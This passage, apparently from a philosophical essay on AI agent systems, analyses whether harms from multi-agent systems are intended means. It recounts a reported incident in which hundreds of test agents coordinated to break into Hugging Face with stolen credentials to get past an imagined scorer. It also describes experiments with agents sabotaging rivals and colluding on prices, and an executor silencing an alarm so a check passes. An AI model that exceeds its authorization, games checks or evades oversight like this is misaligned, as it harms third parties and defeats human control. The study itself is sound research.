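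So the note comes fairly close to Otto's notebook. But Clark and Chalmers's argument can extend a mind only to what the record contains, and this record contains nothing about a gate or an alarm. At most it gives the system a standing instruction to set S-12 low. The stored document does identify S-12 as the alarm, but the system didn't consult it in any call when it was relevant, so by these criteria the system didn't believe that S-12 was the alarm.

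In *The Narrow Mind*, Gertler objects that Otto's notebook affects what he does only through the belief he forms when he reads it. If he misread "51st Street" as "53rd Street", he would walk to 53rd. Once we know that belief, the notebook adds nothing to the explanation of his walk. The objection fits agent systems especially well because a model call depends only on its input. If the scaffold deleted the note just after loading it into the input, the call would be just as likely to produce the same command.

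Gertler accepts a drawback of this position. Inga's ordinary memories also affect her walk through the belief she forms when she recalls them, so they too would belong to her mind only in a derivative sense. So would a person's intention to fly home on Sunday while that person is thinking about lunch. Explaining behaviour over days or weeks requires such states, whether or not they are strictly mental. An engineer may only need to know that changing the note changes what later sessions do.

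Gertler also imagines that Otto shares his notebook with his twin, who relies on it just as much. On Clark and Chalmers's view, each entry would then be a single belief held by two people. In many agent systems, several agents likewise read and write one set of notes. If those notes are part of each agent's mind, we can't use them to tell where one agent ends and another begins.

### Does following a note carry on the intention?

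An instruction is closer to an intention than to a belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three forms of intention: intending to do something in the future, doing something intentionally, and doing it with a further intention. The saved plan for S-12 covers all three because it states a future action and its purpose. A session that follows the bare instruction can set S-12 low intentionally, but the note doesn't give it the further intention of opening the gate.

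In *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, Bratman treats intentions for the future as commitments that guide later planning. In his example, he intends to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday evening, so he has to work out how to get to the airport. His other plans rule out some options. He can't take the afternoon limousine because he is meeting a friend then, so he chooses between a taxi and a bus. When the time comes, his intention will normally control what he does. He also won't keep reconsidering the decision, because planning ahead would save no effort if he did.

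A session with the bare instruction can do some of this. If the usual command for setting S-12 low fails, it can look for another, just as Bratman looks for another way to the airport. It can also reject a maintenance job that would set the signal high again before the release. But it can't replace the instruction with something better, whereas a session that was also given the purpose might ask an engineer to correct the check.

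A plan carried across sessions may also be poorly timed. In the experiments by Das and colleagues, agents in the second session attempted the harmful action in 72% of runs when they had the opportunity, and in 32% when the researchers removed that opportunity. The notes clearly influenced what the agents did, but many agents failed to recognise when to act.

Stability is the hardest feature to judge. Some notes stayed effective for 100 sessions, which looks like strong commitment. On Bratman's account, a person normally reconsiders an intention only when a relevant belief or desire changes, and sometimes not even then. But a session that doesn't know the purpose can't tell which changes are relevant, so it has no reason to stop if check 7 no longer depends on S-12. Bratman also says that people mostly rely on habit to decide when to reconsider, and that it can be reasonable to carry out an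 old intention even if fresh thought would have changed it. Following the note without question therefore doesn't by itself disqualify the session.

The accumulated records fit Bratman's account less well. "Refunds get high ratings" might be a standing belief of the system, but it doesn't commit any session to giving refunds. That commitment has to come from a session that has high ratings as a goal.

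A human example helps to distinguish a single session from the whole system. A woman wants a job that her neighbour is also applying for. To make him miss his interview, she writes in her diary on Monday, "Friday, 8 a.m.: park across the neighbour's drive". By Friday she has forgotten the reason, but she follows the diary and he misses the interview. She doesn't intend that outcome on Friday morning. Yet over the whole week, his missed interview was her means of getting the job, and her forgetting doesn't seem to change that.

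We can say this because the same woman wrote the diary and parked the car. A stranger who found the diary and followed it would have carried out her plan without sharing her intention. Two sessions of an agent system may share a model, a scaffold and a memory. That makes them more alike than the woman and the stranger, but less clearly one agent than the woman on Monday and on Friday. Whether separate agents can share an intention is a further question.

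An experiment could at least show how much of the purpose reaches the later session. Researchers could give agents in some sessions the saved plan and agents in others only the instruction, then make S-12 impossible to change while leaving another harmful way to open the gate. If the saved purpose matters, agents with the plan should look for the other way more often. If both groups look for it equally often, the agents are probably inferring the purpose in the later session, and researchers shouldn't credit the memory with carrying it.

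## When many agents act without a common planner, is the harm still a means?

A planner, its executor and their subagents at least work on one job for one user. OpenAI had meant to keep about 1,200 agents apart, but in July 2026 they found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had asked them to work together, and no agent planned the attack from start to finish. The fullest outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

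### How the attack grew

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each one had to break into a practice program through a particular flaw and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves the break-in. The test's developers estimate that in 30% to 40% of the programs the flaw can't be used to break in, so many agents had impossible tasks. On 8 July, one of these agents noticed that others were using the same software store and left a request for help there. Others answered, and by the end of 13 July the agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files through this improvised message board.

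Within four hours, the agents had a way to cheat on any task, according to Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators. As METR understands it, they could have passed by submitting the flags they had worked out. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that a scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had got the flag in the wrong way. Hundreds of agents therefore spent days looking for a way past this check, which OpenAI had not set up, and the attack on Hugging Face grew out of that search.

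The table shows which agent contributed what, with times in UTC.

| Time | Agent | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July, about 08:00 | PHASEONE10841 | Asked the board for Hugging Face credentials |
| 10 July, about 09:40 | 38148c | Found two working credentials and posted them |
| 11 July, about 04:40 | 38148c | Widened the access beyond those accounts |
| 11 July, morning | CURRENT | Repeated the result and posted it for others |
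| 11 July, morning | MARB051 | Dropped another project, alerted the board and set up a place to organise the work |
| 11 July, about 16:00 | JAN183411 | Gained much deeper access, then took a leading part in assigning work |

PHASEONE10841 requested one restricted dataset, a record of another model's attempts at similar tasks, and didn't mention breaking into Hugging Face's servers. 38148c was probably carrying out an assignment from MARB051 when it found the credentials, and MARB051 focused on Hugging Face only after the access had widened. Each success made possible a next step that no agent could have planned the day before.

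Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board at this stage joined in. By early on 12 July they had reached private database records and private code. At about 01:30 that morning, many runs ended at once for reasons METR could not establish, and all eleven agents it had identified as the attack's main coordinators were soon gone. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July.

### What the agents were after

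METR had an AI model classify the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, with more than one motive allowed per agent. The model classified 97 as interested in the scorer, 89 in task solutions or records of other agents' attempts, and 66 in credentials or shared infrastructure more broadly. When it picked one main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for around 60% and solutions or records for roughly 30%.

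So most of these agents had their own plan to get into Hugging Face as a means to passing the test. Many also knew they had no permission. "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra," one wrote in its reasoning. Another acknowledged that the attack was out of scope, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." In the transcripts it checked for this, METR found no agent that had concluded the attack was part of the task. Unlike the executor in the release example, which could not have known that S-12 was an alarm, these agents had the relevant description available to them.

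Some agents set limits. One recognised the activity as malicious and stayed out of it. Another went on using stolen credentials but decided against rebooting or deleting Hugging Face's machines. When an agent proposed emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access, 38148c, which had itself found the credentials, vetoed this as social engineering, and the agent that proposed it dropped the idea. The agents evidently didn't accept every means that might have worked, although their scruples rarely changed much. METR found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that tried.

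The attack could not have achieved its main purpose, because there was no transcript check to get around, but it can still have been a means. The subjective definition in *The Reasons that Agents Act* depends on the world as the agent believes it to be, and a burglar who opens an empty safe has still opened it to get the money. The mistake suggests a good replay test, which would add a report to the board that an agent had submitted a worked-out flag and passed. If the imagined check was the main reason for the attack, few agents should now join. Outsiders can't run this test on the original system, because about 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI has since deactivated and closed even to its own researchers.

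### What no single agent held

On 9 July, an agent with the same impossible task as PHASEONE10841 and a much larger budget took over PHASEONE10841's notes and became the board's main coordinator. It sent hundreds of assignments, and the agents that received them often passed parts on to others. METR sampled 30 agents at random and found that nine had at some point received work that traced back to this coordinator. An agent at the end of such a chain could be several steps away from whoever decided the work was worth doing. These chains resemble a tree of subagents, except that no scaffold set them up and an agent could refuse the work.

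The agents also developed rules that kept shared work going when one of them disappeared. In one case, a file that a team relied on vanished, and the agent responsible for it stopped answering. A teammate hesitated to break the rule that only one agent should write the file, so it looked up what the team had done in an earlier emergency. It then announced a countdown so that others could object, and restored the file from its own copy. The missing agent later returned and thanked it. The rules didn't always work this well. Another agent gave others about 40 seconds to object to a riskier step.

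More surprisingly, some agents gave up their own chances of success to help the group. Some experiments on the board were likely to end the run of any agent that tried them, so coordinators looked for volunteers with little budget left. KAM1196A had promised to run one, then tried to put it off. Another agent pressed it to run the experiment as promised, arguing that KAM1196A's own task was already lost and that the result would help hundreds. In its reasoning, KAM1196A weighed the budget it would lose and decided to go ahead, though METR couldn't confirm that it did. But the agent that had first proposed one kind of risky test removed it from its own run minutes before submitting, because it judged that the danger to its task outweighed the benefit.

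An agent that cares only about its own task gains nothing from a test that ends its run. These agents must have been pursuing a wider goal or habitually doing what other agents asked. But KAM1196A knew what its test was for. Its reasoning is good evidence that the agents shared a goal, but it doesn't show that a harm can be a means when nobody planned it.

The agents with no clear idea of how the attack would help are closer to the case we are looking for. JAN183411, which did as much as any agent to extend the attack, hoped to find other agents' logs. It noted that one search had already found nothing, and reasoned that even logs of failed attempts might contain something new and that it had the budget to help others. METR describes many agents as broadly hoping to find something interesting to share. New arrivals often joined whichever part of the work was active without thinking much about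 whether it would benefit them. For such an agent, the connection between the break-in and a passing score was mostly in what other agents had written on the board.

The main coordinator was interested in the attack for a different reason. It thought Hugging Face's computers might also be running the test's target programs, and it sent agents to look for a connection. After they found none, it seemed to lose interest in the attack. We would expect this from an agent whose means had turned out to be useless, but its transcript ends soon afterwards, so it may simply have run out of budget. The other agents carried on because the attack served several aims, and most of them wanted information about the scorer.

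Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, suggests two overlapping ways to understand what happened. Contact with the group may have made each agent behave worse, or we could treat the group itself as an agent less aligned than its members. Researchers could get some evidence on this by copying an agent partway through the attack, with its whole context, and cutting the copy off from the board. The copy should keep trying to get into Hugging Face if contact had changed the agent, and drift back to its own task if the group was directing it.

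Anderson also points out that an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and METR's transcripts cover only those that used the board. The figure of over 90% therefore describes an in effect self-selected group, so we can't infer from it that ordinary agents would join an attack once they saw others doing so. Training may also have contributed. Anderson reports that OpenAI believes training agents to work as subagents was an important reason they deferred to one another.

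### How far to trust the account

The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol. About 5% of the agents in the incident had run on that model. METR found that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and in one case its summary did not make clear that an agent's action was plainly malicious. METR noticed no deliberate deception by Sol but isn't confident that it would have. METR also didn't have time to check the classification of the 100 agents carefully, so the figure of 97 is rough.

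The records cover a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board, and about 7% of the transcripts contain entries that agents falsified, apparently as small tests. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, and it allowed only thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning. METR says the redactions removed nothing else important to its conclusions, except where the report notes it.

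Critics objected that the investigation was hardly independent, since OpenAI chose the dates and the questions, could cut material, and would decide whether to invite the same people next time. One critic noted that agents were already coordinating on 26 June, the first day in scope, so the report can't explain how the coordination began. To its credit, OpenAI twice invited the investigators back and gave them much fuller data. METR acknowledges that concern about discouraging companies from inviting outside investigators affected some of its judgement calls, but it stands by its findings.

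The sequence of events seems well supported, since the investigators could trace nearly all of a sample of 100 messages to the agents behind them. Claims about motives depend on the agents' written reasoning and on Sol's reading of it. The reasoning may be fairly candid. The agents worked hard to mislead the scorer about their actions, but they seemed to assume that it wouldn't read their reasoning, and METR found no sign that any of them had altered their reasoning to deceive.

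### A jammed queue

In experiments that Anthropic published in August 2026, agents managed queues of jobs for a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They soon set up programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run, the agents made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs, roughly one for every 20,000 requests.

Each request was a means to getting that agent's own job accepted, but the jam was not a means to anything. If the system had been guaranteed to stay jammed, no agent would have had less reason to send requests. If the system had been fast enough to handle every job, all of the agents would have been better off. The jam was a side effect of many actions together, and no single action would have caused it.

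The agents' similarity made the problem worse. Anthropic found that agents running the same model in similar situations tend to make the same choices. In another test, 18 of 30 agents gave their branch of a shared project the same name. If one agent makes a poor choice, the others are likely to make it too, so a group can cause a large harm that looks organized without any coordination. An investigator who sees hundreds of agents do the same thing at the same moment should therefore check whether they had any contact before concluding that they had a plan.

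Groups can also do harm by failing to combine facts that their members hold separately. In Anthropic's test with facts scattered among agents, the groups that chose the worse option gained nothing by it, and their mistake was a by-product of how the facts were divided.

Harm can be a means for every agent involved without being a means for any group of them. Anthropic gave three agents the same software to translate, each into a different programming language, without telling them about one another. With every model tested, agents began to sabotage their rivals, for example by disabling the rivals' accounts. Each act of sabotage was a means to finishing that agent's translation, and the agents often said so in their reasoning. But the three shared no goal that an unusable system would have served. The conflicts ended in a truce in 98% of 120 runs with Mythos 5, while most runs with Sonnet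 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled.

### Prices that match without an agreement

Anthropic also had between three and eight agents sell the same goods with the same costs, each trying to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost at once, and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. In that version, every seller had the plan in its own context. When Anthropic then removed all direct communication, the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny, using the public list of offers.

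The second version is much harder to classify than the jam. Every seller gained from the high prices, and that gain was money the buyers lost. But no seller could keep the market price high alone, because buyers would go elsewhere.

*Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) defines sellers as colluding tacitly when nobody has instructed them to collude, their combined earnings are higher than they would be under competition, and no seller can gain by breaking away, given how the others would respond.

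A small example shows why the response matters. Three sellers each have a cost of $10, and there is one sale per round, which goes to the lowest price. If all three charge $16, they share a profit of $6 and earn $2 each. One that charges a cent less takes almost the whole $6. Let γ, a number between 0 and 1, be how much a seller values the next round's profit compared with this round's. Keeping to $16 is then worth

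2 + 2γ + 2γ² + … = 2 / (1 − γ).

If the others answer a price cut by selling at cost from then on, the seller that cut its price gets about $6 once and nothing afterwards. Keeping to $16 is at least as good when 2 / (1 − γ) ≥ 6, which means γ ≥ 2/3. If the others ignore the cut, the seller gets about $6 in every round, and cutting is better for any γ. So the price stays up because of how the sellers would react to a cut, even if none of them ever has to react.

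Huang and colleagues looked for such behaviour among three sellers over ten rounds. The sellers could send each other public messages, but their instructions didn't mention collusion. In 4 of 15 runs, prices rose steadily or stayed high. This happened in one of the five runs with plain instructions, three of the five that gave the sellers a patient, long-term character, and none of the five that only gave general advice to think long-term. With so few runs of each kind, these differences could easily be chance. The researchers also identified collusion from prices alone, so they tested the first condition of their definition but not the second.

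The same gap makes Anthropic's result hard to interpret. The sellers may have kept prices up because each expected a price war if it cut them, because each habitually copied the lowest offer, or because the same model worked out the same price several times over. A researcher could test the first explanation by adding a seller that always undercuts the rest. If the others punish it and then return to the high price, they were jointly maintaining that price. Hiding the list of offers would test the last explanation, since copies of one model that reach the same price independently should still do so without the list.

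In another of Huang and colleagues' experiments, the agents stated their plans openly. Three agents, A, B and C, each needed ten hours on the same computer, which was cheap for only the first 20 hours. An agent that had just finished a stage of its work could move another to the front of the queue. In four of six trials A used this power, each time to move C ahead of B, who was next in line. In its logs A wrote of "creating an ally", and C often moved A to the front in return. When the move was free, A and C tended to use up all the cheap hours, and B couldn't finish. When it cost $80, the alliance usually ended after one exchange, and B was shut out less often.

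Taking the cheap hours was a means for A and C, and their behaviour changed when the price of doing so changed. B's failure was mostly a side effect, because A and C would have done just as well if someone had lent B a second computer. But in some trials A remarked that its move unsettled its competitors without losing A anything, and in those trials causing trouble seems to have been part of its aim.

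### When agents follow the majority

A group can also hold itself in a bad state that is of no use to anyone. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, simulated groups of 50 agents that each supported one of two opinions. At every step, one agent picked at random saw what all the others supported and chose again, with no memory of earlier steps. Let *m* be the share that supports the first opinion minus the share that supports the second, so that *m* runs from −1 to 1. The agent's chance of choosing the first opinion closely followed the formula

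*P*(*m*) = ½ {tanh[β(*m* + *h*)] + 1}.

Here tanh is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1, *h* is the model's own leaning towards the first opinion, and β is how strongly it tends to follow the majority.

When β = 2 and *h* = 0.2, an agent in an evenly divided group chooses the first opinion 69% of the time, but only about 6% of the time if 95% of the group supports the second. A group that starts with this majority settles with about 94% of its members supporting the second opinion, even though they lean toward the first. With β = 2, a group can get stuck in this way whenever the leaning *h* is weaker than about 0.27.

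De Marzo and colleagues tested nine models on 100 pairs of opinions. More than 60% of the pairs fell in the range where a group can get stuck for Gemma 3 27B, and about 30% did for the OpenAI model they tested. In one experiment, they added 35 agents that never changed their minds, which swung the group to the other side. The group stayed there after they removed those agents. All nine models date from 2025 or earlier and answered with little or no reasoning, so current agents that reason before they choose may be harder to trap.

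The agents in such a group depend heavily on one another, so if a few switch sides, the rest will probably draw them back. But the majority opinion doesn't help the group achieve anything, and the group would hold it just the same if it became more or less useful. A group can therefore maintain an outcome without doing so for the sake of a goal.

Conformity may have contributed to the Hugging Face attack, since at least one agent cited what its peers were doing. To find out how much, researchers could show new agents different versions of the board, separately varying how many others appear to be attacking and whether anyone reports finding useful information. Agents that follow the crowd should respond to the number of attackers, while agents that treat the attack as a means should respond mainly to the reports of useful information.

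### More than the sum of its parts

These cases differ in whether the combined outcome helps achieve a goal the agents share, and in whether the agents adjust to one another in ways that sustain that outcome.

| | Outcome helps a shared goal | Agents adjust to maintain it |
|---|---|---|
| Jammed queue | No | No |
| Majority opinion | No | Yes |
| Matched prices | Yes | Untested |
| Hugging Face attack | The agents thought so | Partly |

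A system-level means needs both, and the adjustments have to happen because the outcome helps. A variant of the release example shows why a useful outcome isn't enough. Suppose twenty agents, working for different teams, are all waiting for the gate to open, and each reads S-12 once a second to check whether it has opened. The traffic overloads the alarm, S-12 goes low, and the gate opens. The silence helped all twenty, but they would have read the signal just as often if the alarm had handled the traffic. The silence was therefore a lucky by-product, like the extra views that one team in the news task got from its faulty ranking code.

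Now suppose the agents notice that the gate opens when traffic is heavy. Whenever one of them leaves, the others read the signal faster to make up for it. They are keeping S-12 low in order to open the gate, and no agent could do it alone. But each has the plan in its own context, so this is an ordinary means that twenty agents share.

If nobody planned the means, something other than a planner has to make the adjustment. For example, the agents might copy whichever script was running the last time a gate opened. Scripts that read the signal faster would then spread, because they were more often running when the alarm failed, even if no agent connected the traffic with the gate. If the engineers disconnected S-12 from the gate, the faster scripts would lose their advantage and stop spreading. This is the same loop as the shop's, except that many agents do the selecting.

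The Hugging Face attack mostly resembles the case in which the agents share a plan. Nearly every agent that joined at the peak seems to have had its own reason to break in, and they coordinated mostly through messages whose senders knew what they were asking for. But no single agent devised the whole route, which took shape as each agent built on what another had posted. The best candidates for a means without a planner are the agents that took up an active line of work without knowing how it would help, and METR did not count them.

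The sudden end of so many runs on 12 July partly tested whether the group as a whole was maintaining the attack. If it was, other agents should have taken over from the missing coordinators, as the teammate did with the lost file. Some agents continued, and one called CDA23 appears to have coordinated part of what remained on 13 July, but activity fell sharply. By then the attack had also produced nothing useful about the scorer. The agents may have stopped because nobody was left to organise them or because the attack no longer looked worthwhile, and the records don't show which.

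## Can an agent system have intentions of its own?

In the release example, a replay test would probably show that the system silences the alarm only when that helps open the gate. Philosophers disagree about whether such behaviour counts as an intention and, if it does, whose intention it is. Much of the debate is about companies, courts and governments, which also act through many members who each know only part of what is happening.

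### Intention as a matter of prediction

*True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) gives the most permissive account. It distinguishes three ways to predict what something will do. We can use its physics, as a cook does to predict what will happen to a pot left on the burner. We can use its design, as when we expect an alarm clock to ring at the time shown on its dial. Or we can take what Dennett calls the intentional stance, in which we treat the thing as a rational agent, work out which beliefs and desires it ought to have given its situation and purpose, and predict that it will act on them. Dennett holds that anything whose behaviour we can predict reliably and extensively in this way really has beliefs and desires, and that having them consists only in being predictable in this way.

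We are free to take the intentional stance or not, but whether it predicts well is an objective fact. Dennett uses this point to answer the worry that intentions exist only in the observer's interpretation, which Rajcic and Søgaard suspect is true of goals. He imagines Martians who can predict all human behaviour from physics. They watch a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors and foresee every movement of his fingers as he dials. But if they don't see that countless other movements would have placed the same order, they have missed a real pattern.

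We can predict the release system rather well by assuming that it wants the gate open and believes S-12 is keeping the gate shut. This lets us predict in a moment a command that someone with enough patience could also calculate from the scaffold's code and the model's weights. We can also predict what the system will do if the company points check 7 at S-15.

Dennett's account also helps decide whether the system knew that S-12 was the alarm. He credits a system with the truths that are relevant to its desires and that its experience has made available. If a man watches someone load a gun and later says he didn't know it was loaded, we hardly believe him. The release system's ignorance is more believable, because no call read the document that explains S-12. Suppose the executor also had the user's instruction to leave alone anything the operators rely on. An observer who credited the system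 with knowing about the alarm would expect it to leave S-12 high, and would probably be wrong. On Dennett's account, then, the system intended to set S-12 low to open the gate, but it didn't intend to silence an alarm.

The executor's aim of getting check 7 to pass explains the command, but not why the release went out afterwards. Crediting the system with this intention explains both, but misses things that the executor's aim explains, such as the executor's failure to look for the document. Dennett allows that one real pattern doesn't rule out another, so he could credit the call and the system with different intentions.

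### The firm's reasons and its members' reasons

Peter French argued in 1979 that a company can have reasons of its own. Suppose three directors vote to build a factory. One wants a bonus, another is repaying a favour, and the third always votes with the chair. The report they approve recommends the factory because it would cut shipping costs. According to French, every company has an internal decision structure, made up of a chart of positions and responsibilities and rules for recognising which decisions are the company's. This structure turns the three votes into one decision by the company, and the company's reason for building the factory is to cut shipping costs, whatever the directors' private reasons were.

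A scaffold is a fairly literal decision structure, since it determines which call reads what and which outputs take effect. In the release example, the planner's line became a step of the system because the scaffold passed it on, and the executor's output became an action because the scaffold ran it. French could say that the system set S-12 low for the sake of the release, even if the executor's input mentioned only a check.

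John Danley raised a difficulty for this view. If a company's charter and official rules define which acts are the company's, and the charter requires it to obey the law, then the company can never act illegally. But if we infer the company's decision-making structure from what employees actually do, we can no longer use it to separate the company's decisions from an employee's private ones.

Engineers would run into the same difficulty. Suppose an instruction file forbids changes to safety signals. If that file is part of the official structure, silencing the alarm wasn't the system's act, which is hard to accept when the system's own command silenced it. Engineers could instead treat the scaffold's code as the structure, since code controls what happens far more strictly than a company's chart does. Silencing the alarm would then be the system's act, but so would every other command the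 scaffold runs, including one issued because a call misread a file name. French's account is therefore more useful for deciding whose act something was than for deciding whether the system meant to do it.

### Three reviewers and one rule

Christian List and Philip Pettit have developed the best-known case for group agents, which relies on a puzzle about voting. *Groups with Minds of Their Own* (Pettit 2003) takes the puzzle from courts with several judges, but three model calls can produce it too. Suppose a background service may be blocking a release. The rule is to stop the service if it is blocking the release and is safe to stop. The scaffold makes three model calls to review the case.

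| | Does it block the release? | Is it safe to stop? | Should the system stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reviewer B | Yes | No | No |
| Reviewer C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each reviewer applies the rule correctly, yet the majority's answers break it. If the scaffold counts the votes in the last column, the service keeps running. If it counts the votes on the first two questions and then applies the rule, it stops the service, although two of the three reviewers would not. Pettit calls this the discursive dilemma. A group can't be sure of both following its members' views on every question and keeping its own views consistent.

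With a third condition, the scaffold can reach a decision that every reviewer would reject. Suppose the rule also requires that someone be available to restart the service. A doubts that the service is safe to stop, B doubts that it blocks the release, and C doubts that anyone is available. Each reviewer has one objection, so all three would leave the service running. But each condition still gets two votes out of three, so a scaffold that applies the rule to those votes stops the service. In Pettit's version, three workers decide whether to give up a pay rise for safety equipment. All three would vote against doing so, but a majority accepts each reason for it.

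If stopping the service does harm, this is a fairly clear model of a system-level means. No reviewer chose to stop the service, but the system stops it because it blocks the release, and would leave it running if two reviewers found that it didn't.

The conflict shouldn't be common. In the version with two conditions, suppose each reviewer answers yes to each question with probability *x*, independently of everything else. Then

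chance of the conflict = 6*x*⁴(1 − *x*)²,

where the 6 counts the ways to assign the three patterns of answers to three reviewers. The chance is highest when *x* is 2/3, at about 13%. Calls that run on the same model tend to answer alike, which would make it lower, since the conflict needs three reviewers who all answer differently.

List and Pettit proved that no voting procedure can always give a complete and consistent set of answers if it also meets three conditions. It must accept any consistent set of answers from each member, count all members equally, and settle each question in the same way from the members' answers to that question alone. A scaffold that applies the rule to the first two answers fails the last condition, because it ignores the reviewers' answers to the third question.

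### From a voting rule to a mind

Pettit bases his argument for group minds on how groups make decisions over time. Suppose a political party announces in March that it won't raise taxes, and in June that it will spend more on defence. In September it must decide whether to spend more on other things. A fresh majority vote could contradict the first two decisions, even if every member is consistent, and a party that regularly contradicted itself would be ridiculed. Any group with a purpose is therefore under pressure to let its past judgements settle new questions, sometimes against its members' current votes. Pettit argues that such a group forms judgements and intentions, keeps them over time and acts on them consistently, and that we have no good reason to require more of an intentional subject.

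An agent system with persistent memory can be in the same position as the party. On Monday, one set of reviewers judges that the service blocks the release, and stores that judgement. On Tuesday, another set judges that the service is safe to stop, and stores that too. On Wednesday, the scaffold can apply the rule to the two stored judgements without prompting any model to decide whether to stop the service.

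List's *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021) extended the comparison to AI. It defines an intentional agent as one that has states representing how things are, states representing how it would like things to be, and a capacity to act on the two together. List treats successful prediction as evidence that a system has these states, whereas Dennett treats it as what having them consists in. The release system appears to meet all three conditions during a run. The subagent's message records how things are, the planner's line gives the goal, and the executor's command acts on both.

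List suggests that group agents are a special case of AI in which the hardware is social instead of electronic. An agent system runs on computers but has the structure of an organisation. The voting results show that a group's attitudes can differ from those of its members. List acknowledges that he has no such result for AI, because people design an AI system but aren't parts of it. An agent system does have parts that answer questions, so the voting results apply to it directly, provided that a call's answers count as judgements.

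Pettit considers the worry that something could behave like an intentional subject only because someone controls it remotely or rigged it in advance. He dismisses this worry for human groups, whose members form the group's judgements themselves. It is more serious for the reviewing system, because an engineer wrote its rule beforehand and the reviewers never notice that their answers conflict. Still, the rule alone doesn't determine the result, which also depends on what the reviewers find. People also apply rules that others taught them, and we don't usually attribute their decisions to their teachers.

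Consistency is a bigger problem for the release system. Pettit expects a subject to draw the consequences of what it accepts, within feasible limits. If the stored document counts as something the system accepts, the system failed to connect it with a command about the same signal. People also forget what is in their files, so one such failure proves little. But the more often a system fails to put its facts together, the less reason we have to treat it as one subject. In Anthropic's test with scattered facts, for most of the models, groups of agents did far worse than a lone agent with all the facts. By Pettit's standard, those groups are poor candidates for having minds of their own.

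### Who chose the questions?

Sceptics regard talk about a group's intentions as shorthand. Anthony Quinton called such talk "plainly metaphorical" and thought that "the working class is determined to resist this law" just means that most workers are determined to resist it. The reviewer example shows that this is too simple, since the system decides to stop the service even though most of the reviewers wouldn't.

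In *Groups as fictional agents*, Moen (2023) accepts that a group's judgements can differ from its members' but still regards group agency as a useful fiction. He starts from a principle he finds in Dennett, that we should credit a system with no more of a mind than we need to explain its behaviour. He argues that individuals control what groups decide, so the individuals' aims are enough to explain those decisions.

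They can do so by choosing the questions. If the scaffold had asked only whether to stop the service, the same reviewers with the same opinions would have kept it running. They can also misreport what they think. Suppose reviewer B is convinced that stopping the service is unsafe and knows how the scaffold counts votes. B can answer no to the first question as well. Then only A says the service blocks the release, so the system leaves the service running. We have to know what B was trying to achieve to understand this outcome, and Moen concludes that the group's mind adds nothing to the explanation.

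Moen's argument from misreporting is weaker for model calls than for committees. A reviewing call can vote strategically only if its input reveals how the scaffold will use its answer. An engineer can prevent this by giving each call a single question and leaving out the rule for using the answers. His point about choosing the questions becomes stronger, because reviewing calls can't change their own agenda, as a committee often can. The engineer chose the questions, so if any individual controls the outcome, it is someone outside the system. But the engineer wrote a rule for services in general and may never have heard of the service that the system stopped. We need both the rule and the reviewers' answers to explain why the system stopped it. Whether we call that combination a mind or a voting procedure may be partly a question of words.

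*What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* reports an empirical test of whether the dilemma commits social scientists to group minds. It concludes that the dilemma only reflects a difference between the rationality we expect of individuals and what we expect of majority voting. On this view, the voting results can help people design institutions but don't show what kinds of minds exist. Spiegel (2026), in *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, asks whether groups really exist and contrasts List and Pettit's account with the psychologist Michael Tomasello's work on how individuals synchronise their intentions.

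Engineers can use the dilemma whichever side is right. A scaffold could poll its reviewers on the conclusion as well as the conditions, and refer the decision to a person whenever their verdict on the conclusion differs from what their verdicts on the conditions imply.

### Intentions that members share

Bratman, Searle and Gilbert start from people who do something together, such as painting a house. As Pettit summarises Bratman's view, you and I share an intention to paint it if each of us intends that we paint it, each intends this because we both do, and we both know all this, know that the other knows it, and so on. Bratman also requires our plans to fit together. If Alice insists on red and Bill on blue, they aren't sharing an activity in his sense, even if they end up painting the house.

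A planner and an executor fall far short of this because the planner's call ends before the executor's begins, so they can't be aware of each other in the way Bratman describes. An engineer could supply something similar by describing the whole system in every call's input, but each call would then have the plan, and the harm would be an ordinary means that several calls share. On Bratman's account, a shared intention is made up of the members' own intentions, so it can't contain a means that no member has in mind. List doesn't think sharing an intention is enough to create a group agent. He treats each worker in a strike as the agent, even though the workers act together.

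Margaret Gilbert's account more easily allows for an intention that belongs to the group. When two people agree to go for a walk together, each may object if the other hurries ahead, and neither can call off the walk alone. Gilbert says they have a joint commitment, which belongs to the pair, so a group could have an intention that none of its members personally has. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had something like these commitments. For example, one pressed another to keep its promise to run a risky experiment.

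Executors seem much less committed to their plans, and often abandoned them in tests by Oota and colleagues. A stricter scaffold could hold an executor to its plan, but that wouldn't amount to commitment, since a lock can also hold people to a decision they aren't committed to. On Gilbert's account, commitments begin with an open agreement, and an executor that receives a plan as part of its input hasn't agreed to anything.

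John Searle thinks shared intentions exist in the minds of individuals. In his example, a sudden storm sends picnickers running to the same shelter, and a dance troupe makes the same movements in a performance. Only the dancers act together, because each has an intention of the form "we are doing this". Searle thinks this can't be broken down into separate intentions of the form "I am doing this". He also thinks a person can have such an intention while being mistaken about the others. A model call whose input describes a team might therefore have such an intention even if the team didn't exist. This assumes that a model call can have intentions at all, which Searle would deny.

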